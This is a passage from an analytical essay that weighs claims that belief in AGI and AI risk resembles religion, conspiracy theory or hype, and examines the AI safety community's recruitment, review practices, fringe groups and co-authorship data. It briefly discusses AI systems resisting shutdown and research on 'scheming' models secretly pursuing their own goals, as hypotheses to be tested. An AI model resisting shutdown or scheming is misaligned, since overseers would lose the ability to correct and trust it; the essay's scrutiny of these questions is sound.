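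In 2010 Geraci held that these promises mattered socially "whether or not they are plausible". He later wrote in *Engineering Prophecies* that the religious parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, though nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. He also conceded that Moravec and Kurzweil had better evidence than a prophet's vision, because anyone can measure improvements in computers. His remaining objections, that exponential growth can't last and that a smooth curve leaves out surprises and costs, are good questions for a forecaster but don't depend on the comparison with religion.

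### The comparison in 2026

Critics now apply the comparison to the whole AI industry. Torres told Religion News Service that the singularity resembles the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven, and that an AI catastrophe resembles the Last Judgement. On this account, people who have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival are hoping for resurrection. Shullenberger calls Yudkowsky a prophet and compares the rivalry among Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to the feuds of splinter sects. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* finds a hell, and a need to convert every unbeliever, in "Roko's Basilisk", a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that tortures anyone who heard of it and did not help create it.

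The Basilisk is weak evidence of what the community believes, since Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and removed it from the site. The religious reading becomes almost impossible to disprove if critics treat this as the suppression of a heresy, because then both preaching a doctrine and deleting it count as signs of religion.

Maréchal is more interested in power than in texts. Until 2025 she thought these ideas too silly to debate, but she changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power". She admits that Musk's views may be among the most extreme in his class, though others in the industry also talk like believers. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) reports that Rayan Krishnan, who runs a firm that tests AI models, told the New Yorker that people say without irony that they want to build "a machine god". But the word "cult" also implies control over members' lives, and neither Musk's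 predictions nor talk of building a machine god is evidence of that.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has studied transhumanists and people who expect superintelligence, both online and at their events, and has found hope among some and despair among others. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world, because AGI always seems to lie in the future. Huang and Brockman have since announced that AGI is here. Some followers of the preacher William Miller made a similar claim after Christ did not return on the day in 1844 that they expected. They decided that the prophecy had come true in heaven, where nobody could check, whereas anyone can check what GPT-6 Astra does.

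Most of these writers leave readers to work out what the resemblance implies. Thelot, however, argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that because the predicted apocalypse is like earlier ones, the warnings should concern policymakers less and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

The trouble with this inference is that much else also sounds apocalyptic. Geraci argues in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement* that science and technology in general took their promise of salvation from Christian theology. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, compares AI researchers with evangelical Christians and climate scientists, and suggests that religious narratives lead Ord to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change. But climate scientists also warn of catastrophe and ask people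 to change how they live, so if their warnings deserve more trust, it must be because of their evidence.

A warning about a real danger of extinction would sound apocalyptic too, so the resemblance to religious prophecy can't distinguish a true warning from a false one. But a true warning doesn't require people to defer to a founder, shun those who leave or grow more certain when a prediction fails. Evidence that AI safety researchers behave this way would support the religious reading, while evidence that they contradict the founder and revise their estimates would count against it. Critics would find such evidence in how the researchers act rather than in how they describe the future.

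### AGI as a conspiracy theory

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares AGI to a conspiracy theory in an essay for MIT Technology Review, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025). He thinks that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a hidden truth that will bring a better future once believers uncover it, and a hope of escape from the horrors of this world. AGI "just about checks all those boxes", he writes. He admits that the analogy isn't perfect and doesn't dispute that AI researchers have achieved remarkable things.

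Heaven interviewed both believers and critics, though he doesn't explain how he chose them. One of the texts he discusses is "Situational Awareness", a 165-page manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. According to Heaven, its idea is that you either see what is coming or you don't. He says readers can get that idea without reading the manifesto, but they couldn't judge whether Aschenbrenner has any evidence.

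The essay's central charge is that nobody can disprove AGI. It rests on a remark by Goertzel, who told Heaven he was surprised that some technically knowledgeable people think language models could become AGI, and added, "you can't prove it's not true". Heaven treats this as a way for believers to avoid being proved wrong. But Goertzel was admitting that he could not refute a theory he himself doubts, about one way of building AGI.

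Heaven is right that no number of failures could refute the prediction that somebody will build AGI, as long as it gives no date. His best example is the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. The model disappointed many enthusiasts, who predicted later dates instead of giving up on AGI. Heaven consulted Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, who had studied People Unlimited, a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others concluded that every death was a suicide.

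Moving a date back can be perfectly reasonable, however. Suppose that someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and a 40% chance of not arriving by then. If five years pass without it, half of the 60% has gone, and the chance that AGI will arrive before the original deadline is now

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.40), or about 43%.

The forecaster's best guess at the date should also move. If AGI was going to arrive that decade, the middle of the range was originally the end of year five and is now halfway through year eight. A sensible person would therefore name a later date and also become less confident. Heaven's suspicion would be justified if believers kept naming later dates without becoming less confident, but he doesn't report how confident they were before and after GPT-5.

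Heaven also observes that AGI, like the most successful conspiracy theories, began on the fringes and then became respectable. Some correct theories have followed the same path. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before accepting it. When Heaven suggested to the AI researcher David Krueger that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger replied that this was backwards, and that the real faith was the sceptics' belief that AGI would not happen.

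Heaven ends by asking who benefits. A senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if AGI were further off, and there would be no point if it were almost here. This remark is better evidence of a motive for vagueness than the comparison with UFO-watchers.

### Deep hype

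In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which follows a breakthrough or a product and fades when people are disappointed. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because almost nobody can check these promises in the present, they keep attracting attention and money. People make them believable through "sociotechnical fictions", which are imagined technologies presented as facts in scenarios, prototypes and technical documents.

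Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that keep this going. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern who will govern it and what it will mean for the economy, rivalry between countries, human survival and ethics.

A vaguely defined technology can attract more kinds of investor than a precise one. Insulin has a specific use, so everyone can see when it fails, whereas AGI's promoters can promise cheap labour to one investor and a cure for disease to another. Such promises appeal to venture capitalists, who look for risky bets with enormous returns. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, then the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up, although AGI had no agreed definition.

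The uncertainty about timing also influences policy. Governments must invest quickly and keep out of the way if AGI is imminent, and nobody can hold its promoters to account yet if it is distant. Talk of an "AGI arms race" with China makes the companies look like strategic assets and helps to justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion computing programme that President Trump endorsed. On this account, much as in Transformer's, warnings of extinction also serve the companies. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

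This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Belsunces Gonçalves analysed "a series of statements and documents" from AGI leaders, gave no rule for selecting them, and used ChatGPT to help find some of the sources. The collection shows that some leaders talk this way, but it can't show how often they do, or that investors paid for the promises rather than the measured improvement of the models. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 together set off a wave of media coverage, but wrongly places the letter six days after the testimony. The letter appeared almost eight weeks before it.

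The quoted forecasts also do not recede in the way the theory predicts. Legg estimated in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028. Amodei said in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. These dates are within four years of each other, and Legg's is about two years away.

Belsunces Gonçalves says that nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain–computer interfaces also fit the pattern of deep hype. Paralysed people have already used brain–computer interfaces to move a cursor, so the label describes how people promote a technology, not whether it will work. It is also hard to say what would count against the diagnosis. Predictions of paradise and of extinction both count as deep hype, and Belsunces Gonçalves treats Altman's remark that the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way" after AGI as a further sign of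 ambiguity. ChatGPT's success reinforced a 2020 finding by OpenAI researchers that larger models performed better, but Belsunces Gonçalves takes even this successful prediction to have blurred the line between fiction and fact.

Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes part of the conclusion, calling AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible" after saying that researchers disagree about its feasibility. If AGI is feasible, its promoters may be exaggerating a real possibility.

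A better test of whether the warnings are hype would be to compare what executives say in public and in private. If the warnings are mainly hype, executives should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes Coxon, a former employee, as reporting the opposite, that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. This is only one person's account, but it is the kind of evidence the test requires.

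### What people mean by AGI

Criticism of the term itself has firmer support. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) classified the choices behind influential definitions of AGI and human-level AI. They did not sample definitions systematically, but examples were enough because they aimed to show that definitions differ, not to count how many people favour each.

They start from the idea that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who decides which abilities count as intelligent is also deciding, in part, which abilities are worth having. They found nine places where people who define AGI make such choices:

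| Choice | One answer | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work | Other kinds of work matter too |
| Physical tasks | Steve Wozniak's test: enter an average American home and make coffee | Mental tasks are enough |
| Process | The machine must work as a human mind does, perhaps consciously | Only the results matter |
| Generality | The machine must adapt to new goals and situations | Bostrom: it could surpass people without being general |
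| Individuals or groups | Compare one machine with one person | Compare it with all of humanity's combined ability |
| Goals | Intelligence is skill at achieving any goal | It includes judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Measurement | Include only what researchers can measure | Include abilities that nobody can yet measure |
| Choice of tasks | Language models already do the most important ones | Arithmetic and logic are essential |
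| General factor | Look in machines for the factor behind human IQ scores | That factor may not cause anything even in people |

The claims about AI risk assume that a machine could be very good at pursuing a worthless goal, such as making paperclips. Someone who thinks intelligence includes good judgement about goals would deny that such a machine was intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous whether or not it was called intelligent.

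Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't see the disagreement as a flaw, since people with different values will want different machines. They also warn that AGI's sceptics may treat their target as more uniform than it is. Heaven and Belsunces Gonçalves both sometimes do this by using one company's promises as evidence about everyone who takes AGI seriously.

In 2025 the three wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* with thirteen other researchers. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. Another is "supercharging bad science", in which a goal is so vague that researchers can interpret almost any result as progress, or present something they stumbled on as a hypothesis they had set out to test. A third, "presuming value-neutrality", is treating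 a political or ethical choice as a technical one, for instance by proposing a universal measure of intelligence without asking whose goals it serves.

The "goal lottery" is the adoption of goals because of luck or incentives rather than merit. For example, researchers chase high scores on popular benchmarks because the scores bring money and prestige, even when they predict little about how well a system will work in practice. "Generality debt" builds up when developers promise a general system and so put off deciding what it is for, much as programmers who write hasty code leave work for later. "Normalized exclusion" means that the people whose lives AGI would change have little say in its goals, and neither do experts in other fields or researchers without access to enormous computers.

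Commercial interests can also shape how AGI is defined. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* contrasts the standard in OpenAI's charter with a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft used $100 billion in profit as the test. A company could pass that test with a very popular product that was worse than people at most work.

The sixteen researchers argue from examples and don't measure whether research aimed at AGI is worse than other AI research. They say the traps exist throughout the field, and that concepts such as privacy and fairness are just as contested. To test whether AGI makes the traps worse, someone could compare how often other teams manage to reproduce results from papers that invoke AGI and from similar papers that don't. The researchers also admit that a better definition might avoid the traps, but they think "AGI" has so much cultural baggage that it would still encourage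 unscientific thinking.

One of their examples is deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, which most researchers neglected for decades, partly because gatekeepers disliked unfashionable ideas. This is a good argument for funding a variety of approaches. It also means that the ridicule AGI researchers met in the 2000s was weak evidence that they were wrong.

### Predictions that sound like prophecy

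Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, describes hearing Musk predict that "Money won't matter in 2036". Kahn first considered this as an economic forecast, then decided it was a religious vision of an ideal future. Kahn may be right about why Musk said it, but the prediction has a date, so people can check in 2036 whether money still matters.

In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in about 1758. People had long treated comets as omens, and Halley died sixteen years before the date, so he could not be held to account for an error. An amateur astronomer saw the comet on Christmas Day 1758. Although the prediction sounded like prophecy, Halley had derived it from a theory of gravity and records of earlier comets, and other astronomers could repeat and correct his calculations while they waited.

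AI forecasters usually give probabilities, which are harder to test than Halley's date for the return of his comet. If someone gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 and it doesn't, the forecast may still have been reasonable. A long record of forecasts is easier to judge. If only one in ten of the events someone gave an even chance actually happened, that person was clearly overconfident.

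Forecasters can't build up a record like that for human extinction, but the argument for expecting it has earlier steps, any of which could prove false before an extinction. One is that a capable system with the wrong goal will resist being switched off. If systems kept letting people switch them off however capable they became, even when they had a goal to protect and no sign that anyone was watching, the case for alarm would be much weaker, whether or not the people making it sounded like prophets.

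## Interviews and first-hand accounts from inside the community

Texts can show how AI safety researchers talk, but learning whether they defer to a founder or punish dissent requires spending time with them, which few scholars have done. In *Taking the AGI pill*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes Sam Altman as saying that most of OpenAI's staff went through a process of "really grappling with" AGI, and that the rest of the world will now do the same. Carrigan calls for research on how people come to believe in AGI, having so far found only journalism about it. The nearest thing to such research is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in First Monday in 2024.

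### How Ahmed and colleagues studied the community

The five worked together at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Ahmed had met people from this community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, where they came to AI events but remained outside the mainstream. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, began giving the community large sums. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see how the money would affect an already close-knit and well-placed group.

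The team asked how the community's social, intellectual and organisational habits sustain it. They started with the Future Fund to find out who did AI safety work, then examined the four sites, from web forums to prize competitions, where they think the community forms. In a separate project, they asked people who work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, about their daily work and how they knew they were making progress.

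The Future Fund's grantees are bound to have some tie to effective altruism, so a list that starts from that one fund can't show how much safety research goes on without such ties. The list also includes people who hardly belong to the community, such as some computer science professors who took the money to get out of teaching for a semester. Ahmed says they thought of it as just another grant.

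Ahmed is a critic of the movement. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she called the public release of ChatGPT a "marketing stunt" and said that many researchers consider the field pseudoscientific. But she also said that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them believed in longtermism or called themselves effective altruists. Some wore the movement's merchandise but told her they just liked the community. Her account of their sincerity is credible because she had no reason to flatter them.

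### The four sites

Career advice draws people in, and its main source is 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism and ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It lists jobs that it thinks could reduce the risk from AI, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed points out that AI risk scored well partly because it was neglected, which it no longer is now that so much money is going into it.

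The forums then teach newcomers how to argue. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that LessWrong's moderators read every new member's first contribution before it appears. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from members who have earned more approval count for more. The same source describes a fairly uniform readership: 56.5% work in computing, 67.1% are atheists, and 63.9% favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Moderation and voting keep out spam and cranks, but they could also keep out people who reject the community's assumptions. Testing this would require comparing the scores of equally careful posts for and against the risk claims.

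Members use forecasts to compare their views. A person's "timeline" is how soon they expect AGI, and their "p(doom)" is the probability they give to catastrophe. People who have never met can use these numbers to see at once where they disagree. The forecasts also affect how people work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. A short timeline can therefore lead people to skip the scrutiny that might have corrected it. The accuracy of such forecasts has to be checked against the record, because interviews can't establish it.

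Research often appears first on the forums, where people quickly build on each other's unreviewed work because they think the matter is urgent. Ahmed and her colleagues wondered what it means to produce knowledge about something so speculative. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, the abstract of a sociology paper, describes how safety researchers do this by making imagined dangers tangible with experiments, including "existence proofs" and "stress tests". An existence proof is a single case of a system behaving in the feared way. It shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is, and other laboratories can try to reproduce it.

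Prize competitions bring in outsiders and reward them for addressing the funders' questions. The Future Fund (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's companies in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest, which drew 135 entries. Six winners shared $225,000, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

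Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the organisers of a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalists had put the risk of extinction from AI far below the specialists' estimates. A funder that wanted only agreement would not have rewarded their work. But the contest was about how soon advanced AI would come and how dangerous it would be, so people who thought the whole subject a distraction from present harms had less reason to enter.

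### From a student group to a laboratory

Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imaginary computer science student who ends up building language models. Other accounts can fill in the steps.

The student joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The student may have joined out of concern for animal welfare or preventing pandemics. Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher whose work Ahmed recommends, calls such causes "public EA" and distinguishes them from a "core EA" concerned with AI and transhumanism. Ahmed says she and her colleagues have seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Even so, the student would find it hard to miss core EA for long, since effective altruists argue about it on public websites.

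Soon the student may be recruiting others. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong about building the field, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The post also notes that if everybody recruits, nobody does the research. Another problem is that someone who has spent a year persuading friends of an idea will find it embarrassing to drop.

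The student next joins a training programme such as MATS, which pairs beginners with established researchers. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The student then takes a job, which at Anthropic might pay $400,000 a year by Ahmed's estimate, and moves to the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Transformer, almost every safety researcher there has close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company.

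Secular Solstice is a rationalist ceremony held in December, with songs, readings and a choir. Duncan says nearly five hundred people attended the 2025 ceremony in Berkeley. At its darkest moment, the organiser told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it."

The student would now lose a salary, a circle of friends and a part in saving the world by deciding that the danger is small. That makes belief in the danger harder to give up, but it doesn't make the belief insincere or false.

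The path into the field also selects for people who accept the argument for AI risk. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument, and the 50 who find it convincing keep coming to meetings. If those 50 go on to staff the field, they will all agree that the risk is serious, whether or not the argument is good. Knowing why the other 950 left would be more informative, but nobody seems to have asked people like them.

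People with established careers have a harder time getting into AI safety. *New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* describes interviews with thirteen professionals who had worked for an average of fifteen years in fields such as law, policy and technology. They called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring this way is common, but it slows the entry of the people most likely to bring different ways of thinking.

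### Conviction inside the companies

For her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and drew on company memos and messages, according to The Nation (2025). She had little direct access to the company, which had refused to speak to her for three years after she wrote a critical profile of it.

Her most striking scene is of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burning a wooden figure that stood for a deceitful superintelligence. He did this twice at company retreats, in front of employees, so it is hard to see it as a performance for investors.

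Hao told Big Think that OpenAI's culture has a "quasi-religious sense of purpose", which she thinks Altman cultivates. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, she partly attributed the culture to who joined. OpenAI took up AGI when most scientists looked down on the term, so it attracted the few who already believed in it. She said their conviction was quasi-religious because there was no scientific evidence that anyone could develop AGI. That objection was stronger when she made it in 2025 than it is now. Whatever one calls today's systems, they have improved much as the believers expected, so the believers' confidence was not simply a matter of faith.

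In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the book, Hao describes how effective altruism spread through the industry. She writes that its members in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived, partied and slept only with each other, and that newcomers were "quickly indoctrinated into a broader set of dogmas". She doesn't say how many people this describes. Transformer, which is closer to the movement, describes the same social world more mildly, so there is little doubt that this social world exists.

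But the chapter also describes many people who refused to conform. The founders of Anthropic left, and others came to feel that OpenAI had turned their safety work against its purpose. The company's research on how models improve with size, on writing code and on learning from human feedback began as safety projects, but together they produced the commercial language models that the researchers feared. Hao concludes that the two sides were "preaching from the same bible", since both thought AGI was coming and wanted people like themselves to control it. Even so, they disagreed about the danger strongly enough to break up the company's leadership.

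Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has tried to find out how people live with such beliefs. She told 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Ahmed studied, about her hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading laboratories. When she asked what they would advise a 17-year-old with average grades, most said they had no idea.

Sun said it was not uncommon for researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%, so she asked them why they were building it. The more common answer was that the gamble was worthwhile because AI could end disease and poverty. Others thought somebody would build it anyway, so they might as well make it safer and secure their own share of the wealth. A few influential people she met didn't much mind whether humans stayed in control.

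Nobody can check Sun's off-the-record interviews, and she gives no counts. Some of her subjects were friends, and she acknowledges that a researcher at a party may exaggerate for effect. Still, her conversations suggest how someone can sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway. They also suggest that altruism is not the only thing holding the community together, because people who believe AI will soon make most labour worthless have a reason to want shares in an AI company.

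### Criticism from members

The community's own members have made some of the sharpest complaints about it. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*. They took human extinction seriously and wanted it studied better, but they criticized what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being.

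Cremer and Kemp argued that this approach builds values that few people share into the definition of the problem. Those values influence which risks researchers study and which remedies they recommend. A person who thinks the future might contain trillions of happy digital minds may accept drastic measures, such as mass surveillance, to protect that future. Cremer and Kemp proposed separating the empirical question of how humanity might die out from the moral question of what kind of future would be good. They also wanted a wider range of people to work on both questions, and more democratic ways of deciding what to do about the risks.

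Cremer and Kemp wrote in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing their paper. Some colleagues had urged them not to publish, often because they feared that criticising leading effective altruists would put funding at risk. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

Their account is evidence that the fear existed, which matters even if no funder would have withdrawn a grant. A junior researcher who expects to lose a grant will keep quiet, and the funder may never learn that the researcher had something to say. This is one case, told by the people involved, who did manage to publish. But we hear about such pressure mainly from those who resisted it, so published complaints probably understate how often it succeeds.

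Other evidence suggests that members disagree more than outsiders suppose. McLean (2024) interviewed seventeen AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, though many still thought the main threat was AI taking over. McLean also asked what big mistakes the community had made. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the answers included insularity, neglect of policy and too much abstract reasoning, which outside critics also complain about.

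McLean sensibly asked the seventeen interviewees to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, but seventeen is a small sample. If nine of them held some view, and they were a random sample of the field, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 74%. They were not a random sample, so even that range is too narrow. The interviews show that experts disagree about important questions, but not how opinion divides across the whole field.

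### Forum review and peer review

When a researcher submits a paper to a journal or conference, an editor or organiser asks a few specialists, usually anonymous, to judge whether it deserves publication. On a forum, the author publishes first and anyone interested can reply. Both systems are meant to catch errors, but they catch different kinds.

Forum review is fast and public. Readers can see an objection, the author's reply and whether the reply satisfied anyone, while most journals keep their reviews private. Transformer credits LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum with detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely match. LessWrong also carries harsh criticism, such as a 2023 post in which the AI professor David Krueger explained why some established academics think the site's users are very confident but know very little.

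The weakness of review on a forum is that the reviewers choose themselves, and no editor can demand an answer from a statistician who has never heard of the author. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one common reply was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they were too busy or didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

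In mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world ignore the mainstream literature and "reinvent" existing methods. A competent outside reviewer would have spotted the duplication quickly.

Transformer also quotes a team of researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers badly wanted the animals to talk, and they read too much into the animals' behaviour. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of people, many of whom already expected dangerous AI. The team still thinks the risk is serious, and wants stronger evidence for that reason.

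In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tried to measure how much checking goes on in the field. None of the ten alignment papers in the pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie infers that independent verification can't be common in the field. But the measure is harsher than it looks, because a paper announcing a new result can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Navaie also coded all the papers alone and included none from other parts of AI research for comparison. A better test would follow each paper for a few years to see whether anyone repeated the work.

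Peer review can be insular too. Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL bundle* appeared in the same special issue. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said they had wanted a "supportive" process because reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping about computer scientists. Those reviewers may have been defending their profession, or may have been right. Either way, the critics set up a friendlier venue in response to unwelcome reviews, much as safety researchers had done.

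Forum review probably works best on details. Readers who know a subject well and care about it will find a mistake in a proof or a badly designed experiment, often within hours. They are less likely to question an assumption they all share, such as the idea that a sufficiently capable system will pursue a goal single-mindedly. For a lay reader, the forums' approval is therefore better evidence that an argument's steps are sound than that its starting assumptions are true.

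### Leverage Research and the Zizians

A few groups in or near the rationalist community have gone badly wrong. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay by Brennan in the magazine Asterisk, is the best account of them. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people connected with such groups, some of whom Brennan knew personally, including former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Because of these ties, people who would have avoided a reporter agreed to talk, but the ties may also have made Brennan kinder to the wider community.

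Leverage Research began as an independent research organisation. Its members developed "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how all of a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of each other's minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to be honest and then saying what they really believed. People then tried to live by the results, so someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

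When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some members experimented with bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Eventually members had to work around each other's beliefs about magic even to decide who would buy the groceries, and the organisation split into factions that fought each other with rituals. Brennan's interviewees didn't blame a single leader, and the trainers who broke people down in six-hour sessions were having panic attacks themselves.

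The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists named after a blogger called Ziz, were far more dangerous. Brennan links them to six violent deaths. She thinks their beliefs caused the violence, whereas academics who study abusive groups often treat such beliefs as an excuse for a leader's control. Following an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, the Zizians believed that a person should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of killing a witness against the group seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog.

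Brennan traces these failures partly to traits rationalists admire, including "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on all the implications of a belief, and "agency", which can mean breaking rules to get results. Both are risky for anyone who has reasoned badly. Rationalists also distrust conventional experts, but this doesn't always make them independent. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both groups, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

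Fear of AI contributed indirectly to people joining abusive groups. Ordinary work can seem pointless to those who believe humanity may soon die out, yet most people lack the skills to do AI research. Brennan thinks some of them join any project that promises to help, and that the unlucky ones end up in an abusive group. Many members of these groups were already vulnerable because they were mentally ill, poor or cut off from their families.

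These groups are not typical of the community. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, and some of those groups did no serious harm. The community as a whole is much larger, and can bring nearly five hundred people to one ceremony in one city. Nobody has worked out whether half a dozen is a high number for a subculture of this size. The Bay Area produced groups obsessed with psychology long before LessWrong, and a fair comparison would have to include them.

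Brennan also found that groups that wrote papers, learned to program or built things mostly stayed sane, while those that spent ten hours at a time analysing each other's feelings did not. Within Leverage, the team that worked on a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that analysed minds. People who have to make an idea work in practice can correct it when it fails. By this standard, a safety researcher who tests real models is in a much healthier position than one who only argues about imaginary ones.

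Accounts like these depend heavily on who agrees to talk. People who left a group in distress have strong reasons to describe it as harmful, people who stayed have reasons to defend it, and both can be accurate. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people's experiences often depend on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. One former member of Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader abused his power, confirmed the abuse but said that running the camp's construction had made him feel capable for the first time.

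The Zizians have no former members to interview, and people who joined tended to cut off their old friends. Brennan therefore calls any account of life inside the group speculative. Still, Brennan has no doubt that decision theory drove the violence. The interviewees agreed, and members had argued for the theory for years before anyone used a weapon.

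## Counts of citations, people and money

Records of papers, staff and grants show roughly how many people the community includes, how far its research overlaps with anyone else's, and how much of it depends on one donor. Interviews and first-hand accounts describe a close-knit community, but they can't show any of these things.

### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, is the largest attempt to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main ones on machine learning and language processing. They searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

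Each paper's score was its number of safety terms divided by its total number of matching terms. A paper with only safety terms scored 1, a paper with only ethics terms scored 0, and anything in between counted as mixed. By this method, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed. An author's score combined the scores of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to associate with one's own kind, by linking authors who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, compared with 68.2% for ethics.

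The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the fields lowers both of those rates but counts only once in the total. These percentages imply that, out of 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join a safety author to an ethics author. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about 506 of the 1,000 links would have joined authors in the same field, instead of about 831.

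The 83% probably overstates the separation, however, because the papers that link people also determine their labels. If four colleagues write two papers on fairness and nothing else in the collection, all four count as ethics authors and all six links among them count as homophily, even if none of them has ever avoided a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels at random, but that can't correct for this effect, because shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote together.

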